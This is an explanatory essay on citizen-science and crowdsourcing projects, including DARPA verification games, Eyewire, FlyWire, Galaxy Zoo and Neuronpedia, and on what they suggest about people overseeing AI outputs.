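Players did contribute to a proof about Hadoop itself. The University of Washington team completed four proofs about its central component, which has about 100,000 lines of code. The researchers annotated the code by hand for the first two, and while doing so found five places where it failed to check untrusted data before using it in a command. The third proof was fully automatic and did not use the game. For the fourth, they used players' solutions, after many corrections, to prove again that the program was safe from the command attacks covered by the first. This was a real success because the game had helped produce a proof about a large program in everyday use. But the team already knew that a proof was possible, and it covered only one kind of flaw.

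### Paid workers and automatic solvers

The second round of games attracted fewer players than the teams had hoped, so three teams also offered their puzzles on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Raytheon BBN Technologies' *Proof by Games* (2016) describes a version of Ghost Map: Hyperspace with all the game elements removed. Workers received one cent for completing a substantial tutorial and a dollar for each level. They finished every available level in less than a day, whereas weeks sometimes passed without a proof on the public website.

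The University of Washington team had a similar experience with Paradox. Paid workers returned 10 to 20 solutions to a level within 48 hours, while volunteers needed a few weeks to produce as many. The solutions seemed equally good, and the high scores were split about evenly between the two groups. *Crowd Sourced Formal Verification* (2016), the final report from Charles River Analytics, which ran the website, recommends that future projects start with paid crowds and add games later. A contest with no cash prizes had almost no effect on how much people played.

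These results support the use of non-experts, but they make the game look less important. Offering points and a space battle attracted fewer useful contributions than offering a dollar. However, the most dedicated volunteers enjoyed the battles in Hyperspace, even though the battles did not contribute to the proof. A project that cannot pay may need a similar feature.

The players compare less well with automatic solvers. Kestrel Technology's *CircuitBot* (2016) reports several attempts to verify the same test module of BIND, a program that helps computers find internet addresses. Verifying the module meant showing that 60,472 conditions held, for instance that the program never wrote outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. An initial analysis had established 2,726 of them before anyone played.

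| Who or what worked on the module | Conditions shown to be safe | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers playing Dynamakr | 3,594 | 39.6 hours | $12.60 |
| Paid workers | 9,139 | 191 hours | $211.40 |
| Automatic solver | 10,203 | 1.1 hours | $0.21 |

The volunteers' cost covers only computing, while the workers' cost also includes their pay, which was very low. At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 191 hours of work would have cost about $1,385, while the solver achieved more for 21 cents.

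Kestrel Technology nevertheless concluded that people could use intuition to escape dead ends in a way that solvers could not yet manage on real programs. It thought its solver stopped too early on the largest models, so people might still have had an advantage there. But the solver did best on the module in the table, the one on which all three had been tried.

Raytheon BBN Technologies gives a counterexample, a short program containing a loop with no fixed end. CPAchecker, which the company considered the best free tool of its kind, could not verify the program with its default settings, but a Ghost Map player who made the right choices could. This is a single example chosen by the game's developers, though, and an expert might have succeeded by changing CPAchecker's settings. Players of the two Ghost Map games produced 2,592 pieces of proof, all for fairly small programs. The system could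 never handle BIND or Linux, its original targets.

### What the developers learned

The developers wanted to attract a mass audience with no mathematical background. According to Dean and colleagues, people with a strong interest in the underlying science would have suited all of the games better. In Xylem, for example, players explored an island and described how its plants grew, a disguised way of finding loop invariants. Casual players disliked the mathematics, while those who liked it wanted more advanced tools. Over nine months, the top 20 players submitted 1,754 invariants. CircuitBot's developers expected thousands of players but attracted a few dozen, and the few who played seriously were software engineers.

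Disguising the task also caused trouble. StormBound's writers tried to explain everything in terms of its fantasy world, which frustrated players who wanted to know what the objects really were. The same team showed the logic openly in Monster Proof, but many players who wanted to help science did not want to study it. They skipped the tutorials and then complained that they couldn't understand the game.

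It is less clear what made the best players good. The programme invited top players to two events, but only one player attended each. Raytheon BBN Technologies concluded that such players approached Hyperspace very differently from casual ones, who "simply don't stand a chance". Charles River Analytics, which helped to run the events, found no useful strategy to teach or automate. It thought these players had succeeded mostly by playing a lot, and that some of their habits did not help them at all. If that is right, an organiser should look for persistence more than talent, but two players are too few to be sure.

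Nobody could tell in advance how hard a level would be. A small level might be impossible, and a huge one might need only one move. Beginners therefore went from carefully designed tutorials straight to puzzles of unknown difficulty. Monster Proof let players bet that a level had no solution. If someone later solved it, that person collected the bet, and if three players reported it as unsolvable, it went to an expert. Players could therefore succeed even on an impossible level, and experts learned where the code itself might be faulty.

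Feedback often came too late to help players learn. Judging whether a StormBound assertion was useful could take days, and fully checking an invariant from Xylem could take many hours of computing. In Foldit, by contrast, the score changed as the player moved the protein. A mechanical check can keep bad contributions out of a project but still be too slow to teach players how to make good ones. Monster Proof told players at once whether they had solved a level, but Charles River Analytics found that players generally did not complete more levels per session as they went on.

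As automated solvers improved, they took over the easy levels that might have kept players interested. Players received only hard levels, and some wondered why they were needed if the computer was doing so much. Real code also made dull puzzles. In a survey of Flow Jam players, levels made from real programs had an average preference rating of 30 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for artificial levels designed to be complex.

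Choosing how much of a program to show each player was also a problem. Raytheon BBN Technologies points out that a security flaw may arise from the interaction of many parts. A player who sees only a small part can deal only with local flaws, which automatic tools can usually handle anyway, but the whole program may be too much to understand. The team also had to hide what the code did, so it withheld information that might have helped players. An organiser who wants strangers to check an AI company's confidential work would face the same conflict.

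### Hundreds of thousands of annotations, and "mixed success"

When the second round of games opened, DARPA announced in *Crowd-sourced Formal Verification Program Generates Thousands of Software Annotations* (2015) that players of the first games had helped produce hundreds of thousands of annotations. The programme's manager, Michael Hsieh, said, "We're excited by these results". That same year, Dean and colleagues wrote that the programme had shown "mixed success", but also reported significant progress towards proofs.

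Both statements fit the figures, but the developers' verdict is more informative, because the number of annotations is a poor measure of progress when so many are true but unnecessary. DARPA wanted to know whether non-experts could make verification faster and cheaper. The programme showed that some of them could supply parts of a proof, often for very little money, but not that they were a better investment than improving the solvers.

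The games did help improve the solvers, though. During the project, StormBound's developers discovered how to automate some kinds of solution, and they automated everything they could in Monster Proof. Kestrel Technology planned to build its new analysis into its main commercial tool. Foldit's players had similarly helped scientists improve Rosetta. A crowd can be worth recruiting for a while even if it mainly helps researchers learn how to automate its work.

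A later game had more success with verification tasks that the leading automatic tools of its day could not complete. *Inferring Loop Invariants through Gamification* (Bounov, DeRossi and colleagues, 2018) described InvGame, which showed players a table of values recorded from a loop and asked for a formula that held in every row. Players didn't need to know that they were looking for loop invariants. Workers from Mechanical Turk found invariants for such tasks. The game used small loops, so it didn't have to present a whole program to one person.

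### Proving the right property

AI systems can now do much of what players did in these games. A system writes a proof, or proposes an invariant, in a language that a proof checker such as Lean can read. If the checker rejects a step, the system can use the error message to try again. Failed attempts use computing time but do not make the final proof less reliable. By late 2026, AI systems had written machine-checked proofs solving problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for decades. A crowd of untrained players probably could not now compete with them at finding proofs.

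Someone still has to decide what to prove. Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof that the result is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list for every input passes, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is valid, so a better checker would not help. The company did not specify that the result must contain the same numbers as the original list, because that seemed too obvious to mention.

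For common kinds of error, experts can write the property once and reuse it. One example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. When Muehlhauser asked whether formal verification would probably have caught it, Tomb replied that a sound tool for ruling out undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose result the C programming language doesn't define, would have failed to prove OpenSSL safe. That failure would have revealed the bug and roughly where it was, without anyone having to describe Heartbleed in advance.

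Other properties depend on what a program is for. In the University of Washington test on Nexus-SS, text written directly into the code counted as dangerous, because it might be a password. In a proof about command attacks, the same text would count as safe, because no outsider could have typed it. The right label depends on which threat the engineer is worried about. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022), an account of work by Galois, advises choosing what to verify with the whole system and its engineers in mind. It reports that the company's proof engineers needed about nine person-months to verify two cryptographic algorithms, and that the resulting theorems were often of little use in explaining to others what the proof had achieved.

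Few non-experts can read a formal property, but they may be able to judge examples of what it allows. A person who has never written a program can see that an empty list is not a sorted version of 3, 1, 2. A nurse may know that a drug pump should not restart by itself after an alarm, even if the engineers forgot to require this. Software could search for unusual cases that satisfy the stated property, and people could say which look wrong. This would catch only mistakes that show up in an example and that an ordinary person would recognise. The DARPA games provide no evidence on how well this approach would work, because experts chose the properties before the players saw a puzzle.

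## What did other citizen-science games show about volunteers and machines?

In Foldit and the verification games, people produced solutions and a machine checked them. In Eyewire and its successor FlyWire, an AI traced nerve cells through images of a brain, and people found and fixed its mistakes. These two are the closest that science games have come to AI oversight. Some volunteers became very good at the work, but as the AI improved, there was less work to do, and paid professionals did most of it.

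### How an AI traces a neuron

To map the connections in a piece of brain, researchers cut it into very thin slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope and stack the images into a three-dimensional block. In *Eyewire II*, Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) cut part of a mouse's retina into about 4,000 slices, together less than a fifth of a millimetre thick. A neural network then estimates where one cell ends and the next begins, and software groups the points between these boundaries into segments, each of which would ideally be one whole neuron.

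*ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes the two ways this goes wrong. In a *split error*, the software breaks one neuron into several segments. In a *merge error*, it joins parts of different neurons. People called proofreaders correct these errors. If a branch stops abruptly, for example, the proofreader looks for its continuation in the original images and joins the two segments. If a segment has an implausible extra branch, the proofreader finds where it was wrongly attached and cuts it off.

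Merge errors usually take more work to repair than split errors. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers therefore often tune the software to join segments only when the evidence is strong. This causes more split errors but reduces the total repair work. The same approach could help with other kinds of AI output if developers can choose which mistakes the system tends to make.

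### Voting in Eyewire

Eyewire launched in December 2012 from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (Kim, Greene and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked. An AI first divided the images into fragments much smaller than a neuron. Each player received a small cube of the retina in which part of one neuron was already coloured. They scrolled through the slices and clicked on the other fragments of that neuron to colour them too. When they submitted the cube, they received a score and a new cube. Wherever a branch left a finished cube, the software created the next one, so a whole neuron could take thousands of cubes.

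Nobody knew the right answer in advance, so the game gave each cube to between five and ten players and rewarded them for choosing the same fragments as the others, much as the ESP Game rewarded matching labels. It combined their answers by a vote on each fragment, giving less weight to players with a poor record. The combined answer was much more accurate than any single player's.

Voting cannot remove a mistake that most players make. Some branches of starburst cells, which help the retina detect motion, are so thin that they seem to end when they don't. Novices tended to stop there, while experienced players kept searching because they knew that most cubes contain no real ending. Laboratory experts, playing as GrimReaper, could overrule the vote. Unlike ordinary players, they could also see how a cube fitted into the whole neuron while they worked on it. A false branch might look reasonable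 in one cube but obviously wrong once it had grown across several. Players could spot such branches in a separate overview of the neurons and report them by chat or email.

The players' accuracy kept improving over hundreds of cubes, or tens of hours of play. For the starburst cells, the researchers admitted only players who had passed a further set of test cubes, and experts had to correct only 8 per cent of the cubes. Players worked on 29 of the 79 starburst cells in the 2014 study, and a small team of paid laboratory workers worked on 59, with some overlap. In the follow-up study, *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs in Parallel On and Off Pathways for Retinal Motion Computation*, players reconstructed 75 cells of a related type and laboratory workers only two.

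These volunteers therefore went from no training to doing most of the work on a difficult kind of cell. But Kim and colleagues wrote that their experience did not support replacing experts with "the wisdom of the crowd". They thought a project should find the experts within the crowd, give them more influence and help other players become experts.

### Editing in FlyWire

FlyWire applied a similar approach to the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. Its AI produced much larger segments, so people mainly corrected them instead of assembling neurons from fragments. Trained users could edit the shared map directly, without a vote, and others could correct those edits later, as on Wikipedia.

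The organisers controlled quality partly by deciding who could edit. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that newcomers completed a tutorial and practised on a full copy of the data. A coordinator tested them before letting them edit the real map. Professional proofreaders practised on more than 200 cells on average. Users marked a neuron as complete when they thought it was ready for analysis, and the software flagged it for review if it later changed a lot.

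The finished map contains 139,255 neurons and took 3,013,513 edits. At an estimated 79 seconds per edit, that is about 33 years of full-time work. The organisers had invited the top 100 Eyewire players to join. The volunteers proofread 18,000 neurons and labelled more than 38,000, according to Amy Sterling, Eyewire's executive director, quoted in BrainFacts' *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*. They therefore proofread about 13 per cent of the neurons, which is impressive for a small group of amateurs, but professionals did most of the work.

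To measure the quality of the result, expert proofreaders reviewed 826 random neurons again. The researchers mixed these with about 3,100 segments they had flagged as possibly faulty, and the reviewers did not know which were which. The original versions scored 99.2 per cent against the reviewed ones, where 100 per cent is perfect agreement. This is strong evidence that another review would change little. But the score is based on volume, so thick branches count for more than thin ones, and many connections are on thin twigs. In the map, 93.7 per cent of the sending sides of detected connections are attached to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7 per cent of the receiving sides are. Raising the second figure to 50 per cent would require proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments. The team focused on the main branches because it could not check everything.

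Volunteers also helped to sort neurons into types, using a visual guide from the organisers. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes how they expanded the guide, read the scientific literature and wrote search tools. Because neurons of the same type often connect to the same partners, one tool listed all the neurons that shared partners with a known example, which left volunteers with fewer candidates to inspect. Volunteers also displayed all the known cells of one type together and looked for gaps where a cell was probably missing.

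A team at Princeton University then checked the labels and finished the work. An algorithm compared each cell's connections with the average for every type, and its label matched the human one for 98 per cent of cells. The researchers examined a sample of the disagreements and found that the algorithm was usually right. The people, who by then included professionals as well as volunteers, had mostly made errors through inattention. Here the machine was used to oversee the people, and this worked because it used the cells' connections, while they had relied mainly on shape.

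### How far AI has cut the work

The players' corrections also helped automate their job. According to the AAU, an association of research universities, AI models trained on the work of Eyewire players became better at tracing neurons, and people moved from tracing to proofreading. FlyWire users proofread as many neurons in four months as Eyewire had in ten years, according to FlyWire's blog.

Huang and colleagues automated some of the proofreading. In one common task, a person sees two segments and decides whether to join them at a certain point. The tracing software chooses pairs for which its own prediction is uncertain. In their fly data, only about 20 per cent of the suggested joins were correct. They trained a neural network on 40,000 earlier human decisions and tested it on 20,000 others. From 1,000 suggestions, 200 of them correct, the network could select about 200 that include 180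 of the correct ones. A person who checked only those 200 would find 90 per cent of the correct joins with 20 per cent of the work.

The researchers also used the network on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them without a human decision on each. Doing this by hand would have taken a proofreader about four years. Two people reviewed a sample of 2,000 proposed joins, and the researchers chose a cut-off with an expected error rate below 3 per cent, according to one reviewer. The two reviewers did not always agree. This was a good use of automation because the fragments would otherwise have stayed loose, but it made the map only 1.3 percentage points more complete.

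Having people check only doubtful cases uses their attention efficiently, but it leaves out mistakes that the software makes confidently. In brain mapping, proofreaders can find many of these mistakes because a wrongly merged neuron has a strange shape. If people reviewed only the AI outputs that another AI had flagged, the organiser would need some other way to find confident mistakes, such as adding a random sample of outputs.

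The largest reported reduction in human work comes from Eyewire II, a new map of a mouse retina. Ströh and colleagues report that the average ganglion cell, which sends signals from the eye to the brain, needed 55 edits, compared with about 9,250 proofreading actions in the original Eyewire.

| Project | What people had proofread | Human effort | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewire | About 400 ganglion cells | About 9,250 actions per cell | Thousands of volunteers, with expert corrections |
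| FlyWire | 139,255 fly neurons | About 22 edits per neuron | Mostly professionals, with laboratories and volunteers |
| Eyewire II, by mid-2026 | More than 25,000 retinal cells, including over 4,000 ganglion cells | 55 edits per ganglion cell | 28 researchers, 72 paid specialists and 11 volunteers |

The fall from 9,250 to 55 is about 170-fold, but the procedures differed. Eyewire gave each cube to up to ten people, and an edit in the new system may do more than an action in the old one. If duplicate plays accounted for a factor of ten, the remaining reduction would still be about 17-fold. The median bipolar cell, a smaller type, needed no edits and took two minutes to check.

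Only 11 of the 111 proofreaders were volunteers, partly because the organisers chose to open the first version only to volunteers who had worked on FlyWire (EyeWire, 2025). But with 55 edits per cell, a project also no longer needs thousands of beginners, and training a few people well makes more sense. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) report in *ConnectomeBench2* that proofreading is still the slowest part of the process. They have released more than 716,000 expert decisions for training automatic proofreaders. Huang and colleagues did not expect the need for human proofreading to disappear soon.

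### Galaxy Zoo: labels that trained a classifier

Galaxy Zoo, which opened in 2007, asked volunteers to classify galaxies from telescope images, for example as spiral or elliptical. It had few features of a game, with no levels or opponents. Lintott and colleagues (2008) reported that about 100,000 people had made more than 40 million classifications of nearly a million galaxies. The volunteers' results agreed well with those of professional astronomers on the galaxies both groups had classified.

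But the size of the crowd did not remove a bias that its members shared. Volunteers reported more spirals turning anticlockwise than clockwise, which, if real, would have been a surprising fact about the universe. When the astronomers showed them mirror images, the volunteers still reported too many anticlockwise spirals, so the imbalance came from human perception. The astronomers could discover this without knowing the correct answer for any galaxy, because they knew how the answers should change when they flipped the image. An overseer could use the same test on a crowd of AI or human judges, for instance by swapping the order of two answers and checking whether the preference changes.

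Later, researchers used the volunteers' labels to train software that took over part of the work. Beck and colleagues (2018) replayed old Galaxy Zoo data through a system that passed each galaxy to either people or a classifier. It would have classified 210,803 galaxies in 32 days, at least eight times faster than the original project, and matched the original labels 93.1 per cent of the time. Walmsley and colleagues (2022) collected 7.5 million volunteer answers about 314,000 galaxies. About 140,000 galaxies received at least 30 classifications, while the rest received around five. A neural network trained on all of them predicted the missing details. Where volunteers had been confident, the network's answers matched theirs about 99 per cent of the time.

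That figure is weak evidence of how well the network classifies difficult galaxies, where volunteers disagreed. It was also calculated by taking the volunteers' answers as correct, so a network that had learned their biases would still score well. Sharing the work makes sense when the aim is to classify more galaxies to the same standard. It is less useful for oversight if the AI has learned to imitate the people who are supposed to catch its errors.

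### Tasks inside commercial games

Most science games have to find their own players, but Project Discovery reached existing ones by putting its task inside EVE Online, a commercial game about trading and fighting in space. Players looked at microscope images of human cells and marked where in the cell a protein appeared, in return for rewards within the game. Sullivan and colleagues (2018) reported that 322,006 players made nearly 33 million classifications in a year, or about 100 each. The researchers combined these with a neural network and reached an F1 score of 0.72. F1 penalises both missed and wrongly reported locations, and a perfect score is 1. The players' answers were useful, but the combined system was still well short of replacing an expert.

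Borderlands Science, a small puzzle in the shooting game Borderlands 3, attracted even more people. Players lined up coloured tiles that stood for the building blocks of microbes' genetic material. Good alignments help biologists work out how microbes are related. Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues (2024) reported that over 4 million players had solved more than 135 million puzzles, and that the resulting family tree of microbes was better than those from the leading automatic methods they compared. The team designed an enjoyable puzzle first and then looked for a scientific task that fitted it.

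This is the best evidence that a game can recruit players on the scale crowd oversight would need. But the average Borderlands player solved only about 34 puzzles, far too few to become as skilled as a good Eyewire player. Commercial games are therefore promising for tasks people can learn in a minute, but not for those that need tens of hours of practice.

### Scored contributors against specialists

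DiagnosUs, an app from Centaur Labs, asks users to judge medical material such as photographs of skin, recordings of heartbeats and ultrasound images. Winn (2023) explains in *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI* that the app mixes in cases with known answers to measure each user's accuracy, discards the opinions of those who do badly and pools the rest. Accurate users win small cash prizes. Most earn "coffee money", although one doctor has made around $10,000. The company sells the resulting labels to developers of medical AI.

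In 2021, researchers used the app for a contest in reading EEGs, recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They held it at a conference attended by about 50 epilepsy specialists, each with more than ten years of experience, and expected the winner to be in the room. Two medical students in Ghana won, and the best specialist at the conference came ninth. Winn also mentions a study in which the app's users labelled lung ultrasounds as reliably as experts, and another in which they classified skin images more accurately than very experienced dermatologists.

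These striking results don't show that ordinary people can do a doctor's job, because about half the users are medical students and most of the others are doctors, nurses or other health professionals. However, in an earlier experiment, the founder, Erik Duhaime, beat professional dermatologists by combining the answers of the best performers from groups of medical students and lay people he had trained. The contest winners were also the best of everyone who entered through the app, so their success is better evidence of the value of searching widely for talent than of a typical user's ability.

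The method also needs specialists to supply the known answers. The app can then find people who are better at one narrow task than most specialists, who rarely have their accuracy measured. Duhaime expects companies to increasingly use such crowds to monitor medical AI after its release. That seems plausible for images whose diagnosis a later test can confirm. But if no specialist can reliably judge an AI's output, the app would have no good way to decide whose opinion to keep.

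### Quantum Moves and the weak baseline

Quantum Moves, a game from Aarhus University in Denmark, shows the need for care in measuring a crowd's success. Players used a simulated laser beam to move a single atom from one place to another. The atom appeared on the screen as a liquid that sloshed if they moved too quickly. They tried to deliver it at rest in as little time as possible, an operation that might be useful in a quantum computer.

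In their 2016 *Nature* paper, *Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games*, Sørensen and colleagues wrote that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails", and that a method based on the players' strategies outperformed the leading algorithms. The claim matched what many people hoped about human intuition.

The physicist Dries Sels (2018) tested it with a simple algorithm that started from a random movement, made small random changes and kept those that improved the result. The algorithm needed no knowledge of the problem and no human examples, yet it found better solutions than any of the players. Sels also showed that the problem was almost entirely one of ordinary mechanics, like carrying a full glass without spilling it, which might explain why people were fairly good at it. *Nature* published a retraction of the 2016 paper in 2020.

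The game had scored the players' solutions properly, but the comparison was flawed. A score can show that players found a good solution, but showing that they were needed to find it requires comparison with a strong automatic method. In a later game, Quantum Moves 2, the same research group (Jensen and colleagues, 2021) let players run an optimiser on their own solutions. The results were roughly as good as those of the best standard methods on a computer cluster. Using the cluster to improve the players' solutions further was the only approach that came close to the best possible result on all three test problems. This claim is more modest than the earlier one, and more believable because the researchers compared several methods.

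The same doubt applies to Foldit's 2010 comparison with a single Rosetta routine, though less to the Dynamakr test, which included a purpose-built solver. Anyone who claims that a crowd helps to oversee AI should compare the crowd with the best automatic checker available for the same money, then test whether the two together catch more errors than the checker alone. They should also repeat the comparison over time, because the Eyewire figures show how much an automatic method can improve in a decade.

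### A few people do most of the work

In nearly all these projects, a small minority did most of the work. Eyewire had more than 100,000 registered players by 2014, and the top 100 had completed about half of the cubes. When FlyWire reached 100,000 neurons and over two million edits, only 201 users, professionals included, had made more than 100 edits, and 138 of them had made more than 1,000. Only 16 citizen scientists had joined since May 2022.

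Most volunteers also leave quickly. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015) examined seven projects on Zooniverse, the website that grew out of Galaxy Zoo, and found that most contributors took part only once and did little. Activity usually declined after a project opened, with brief spikes when the media mentioned it. StormBound lost about four-fifths of its players before they finished the tutorials.

In quick tasks such as classifying galaxies, a visitor who stays for ten minutes can still contribute. But when people need tens of hours to become accurate, the organiser has to recruit a huge number of people to find a few who will stay, and the project may depend on those few. They are also unlikely to represent the public, so a project that wants to know what ordinary people value in an AI's behaviour should not simply count the opinions of its keenest players.

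### Does making it a game improve the work?

In *To Play or Not to Play*, Krause and Kizilcec (2015) compared players from two gaming websites with paid workers on the same two tasks. The simple task was to label a picture, and the harder one was to read a short news summary and write a question that it answered. The workers earned about $7 an hour, and both groups received immediate feedback. Judges who did not know where each response came from rated its quality from 0 to 1.

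Players and paid workers did not differ significantly on the simple task, a picture game. On the harder task, players averaged 0.92 and paid workers 0.78, but this large gap doesn't show that playing a game makes a person more careful. In ten days, 837 people contributed to the picture game and only 238 to the harder one. Krause and Kizilcec suggest that players who disliked the task left, while workers stayed for the money. Players could also skip a summary they found difficult. The analysis covered 50 people in each group, all with at least ten responses, so it left out anyone who quit sooner.

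It may not matter to an organiser whether a game improves people or just drives away the uninterested ones, as long as enough good contributors remain. The verification games suggest that getting enough contributors is harder, since three of the teams turned to paid workers when too few volunteers came.

*Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying on payment alone can make data worse. People who work only for money look for the fastest way to finish, which increasingly means asking a chatbot. The organiser responds with more payment and stricter controls, which make people even less interested in the task itself. The paper cites a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked to draw. Those promised a reward later drew less in their free time than the other children, and their rewarded drawings were slightly worse.

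This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Santy and colleagues draw. The children already enjoyed drawing, so a reward could reduce that enjoyment. Few people check legal contracts for fun, and most would not start without pay. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that higher pay often increases effort and that small rewards can help people begin. They also point to Wikipedia, where unpaid people do excellent work, but its editors choose subjects they care about. An AI developer usually needs answers about the outputs it has, whether or not anyone finds them interesting.

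Santy and colleagues argue that when an organiser divides work into tiny, repetitive pieces, people lose sight of its purpose and become careless. This is troubling for crowd oversight because dividing the work is the main way to make a difficult output manageable for someone without training. Games might keep such work interesting. Santy and colleagues consider them a promising alternative to paid labelling, but know of no game that has collected data for machine learning over a long period.

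DiagnosUs compromises by paying users for accuracy while teaching them something they want to know. Andrews Gyabaah, one of the two students who won the EEG contest, said he started for the money, then noticed that he was doing better than others in the clinic because of what he had learned on the app.

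## What happened when the public was asked to examine AI systems directly?

Some projects have asked members of the public to examine AI systems directly, rather than work on proteins as in Foldit or correct an AI's map of a fly's brain as in FlyWire. People have voted for the better of two chatbot answers, described what goes on inside a model, written rules for what an AI may do, and rated corrections that AI systems write for social media. None of these tasks has an automatic check as dependable as a proof checker, so the organisers needed another way to tell whether the crowd was right.

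### Explaining neurons for points

A language model contains many units called neurons, which only loosely resemble the brain cells in Eyewire. As the model reads a text, each neuron produces a number, its *activation*, for every word or part of a word. A *neuron explanation* is a short description of what makes that number high, such as "names of cities". Researchers hope these explanations will help them understand how models reach their answers. But even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model OpenAI released in 2019, has about 37,000 neurons.

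In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls creating the website Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 and turning it into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players saw snippets of text that had strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 Small, worked out what the snippets had in common and typed an explanation.

The game scored the answer with an OpenAI method described in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). A second language model is given the explanation and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word without seeing its real activations. A program then calculates the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If the explanation is "names of cities" and the neuron responds to "Paris" and "Lagos" but not to "bread", the predictions will be close and the score will be high.

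Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and according to Lin, half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The game's maker also described a flaw in the scoring. If a neuron responds most strongly to "cat" in the phrases "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation would be "cat with a colour before it". But "the word 'cat'" often scored higher, because the scoring model tended to ignore the surrounding words. Players who wanted points therefore had a reason to give the cruder answer, much as Foldit's players had a reason to build long helices.

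The AI had to predict real, measured activations, so the score was more than its opinion of a player's wording. But the score measured how useful an explanation was to that particular model, and a precise explanation that the model could not apply would score badly. Winning half the time is what we would expect if the players and GPT-4 were equally good. That is respectable for people with no technical training, but it gives little reason to recruit them when GPT-4 can explain neurons continuously. By March 2025, Neuronpedia held more than 50 million explanations, so machines must have written nearly all of them.

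The website did offer a better test, because anyone could type in new text and see how the neuron responded. A player could try "green cat" and "sleepy cat" to find out whether the colour mattered. Players could also verify one another's explanations in a separate mode, but when the game launched publicly, its maker had not yet connected their verdicts to the score. He found it hard to make the puzzles satisfying because a neuron may have no right answer, since some respond to several unrelated things.

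Lin closed the game in early 2024 and began building tools for interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models. He explained that the game served only "one facet of a specific research question", while a general platform could help many researchers with different interests. He did not say that the players had done badly.

### Asking a crowd whether an explanation is right

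People can also check machine-written explanations of what a neuron responds to. Usually, raters look at the inputs that activate the neuron most and decide whether the explanation fits them. An explanation that is too broad will pass this test. If a neuron responds only to dogs and the explanation is "animals", every picture the raters see will contain an animal, and they will never see the cats and horses that leave the neuron inactive.

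Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested explanations of neurons in two image-recognition models against a wider range of pictures. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw an explanation, such as "lizard", with 15 pictures and selected the pictures it described. A program then calculated how closely their selections matched the neuron's activations. The workers didn't need to know what a neuron was, because the researchers had turned a technical question into easy ones about photographs.

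Asking three people about every picture in the collection would have cost about $600 for each explanation. Choosing pictures at random would be cheaper, but if only one picture in 1,000 contains a lizard, a random sample of 90 has a 91 per cent chance of containing none. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, an AI model that matches pictures with text, to guess which pictures mattered most. They showed those pictures more often, then gave them less weight to avoid skewing the result. This technique, called *importance sampling*, reached the same accuracy with about 30 times fewer pictures.

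The workers were also wrong about 13 per cent of the time. With something as rare as a lizard, this would produce far more false sightings than real ones, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the workers' answers with SigLIP's guess. For example, if SigLIP gives a picture a 1 per cent chance of containing a lizard and two workers both report one, the chance rises to only about 31 per cent, whereas a 50 per cent chance would rise to about 98 per cent. Pooling answers in this way cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

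With both methods, the researchers evaluated 1,000 explanations for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. They compared five ways of generating explanations. Linear Explanations, a fairly simple method, did best, ahead of newer methods based on large language models, but its average correlation was only 0.19, where 1 would be perfect.

Much of the saving came from SigLIP rather than the crowd. Without SigLIP's guesses, pooling with Bayes' rule worked about as well as a simple majority vote. SigLIP had also helped generate the winning explanations, so it might have favoured them. The researchers reduced this worry by pooling the human answers without SigLIP's guesses, and the same method still came first for both models. A fully automatic evaluation had already ranked it first, so the crowd mainly confirmed that this cheaper evaluation could be trusted.

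The 13 per cent error rate came from a trial with five neurons that had clear, familiar explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot supply knowledge the workers lack, and that a crowd may therefore favour simple explanations over more specialised ones.

### Writing rules for an AI

*Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2020) studied whether people without AI expertise could specify what an AI system must not do. It began with CarefulCar, a game in which 299 paid workers steered a self-driving car around a grid of roads. The workers then judged whether eight moves were safe. When a move took the car onto a one-way road that ended in a roadblock, only 1 to 2 per cent called it safe, even though the crash would come later. When the car could take two one-way roads in turn before a crash became unavoidable, 40 to 51 per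 cent wrongly called the move safe.

The workers wrote no rules in CarefulCar, but some did in a later experiment on Riddle Books, an educational game about maths word problems. Its developers wanted an AI system to learn which of about 100 hints to show a child who was stuck. The workers were asked to rule out hints that would mislead the child. Some judged one hint in one situation at a time. Others used drop-down menus to write a rule for when a hint applied, and the screen showed examples of situations the rule allowed and excluded.

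Each method cost about $109. The case-by-case method produced 269 permitted combinations of hint and situation, and the rules produced 1,246. The study's first author checked 200 of these without knowing which method each had come from. He judged 24 per cent of the case-by-case permissions and 41 per cent of those from rules to be correct. Rules were more efficient and more accurate, but most of what they permitted was still wrong. The 1,246 permissions also came from only seven workers, so a single bad rule could account for many of the errors.

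Asking people to explain their decisions seemed to help. When workers judging single cases had to explain each "yes" but not each "no", 87 per cent of their permissions were correct in one experiment and 73 per cent in another. These figures are promising but rest on only 15 and 11 answers. Mandel and colleagues conclude that their tools make the task accessible to non-experts. That fairly describes the menus, but an AI that followed the resulting rules would not have been safe for children to use.

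### The rating rule in Community Notes

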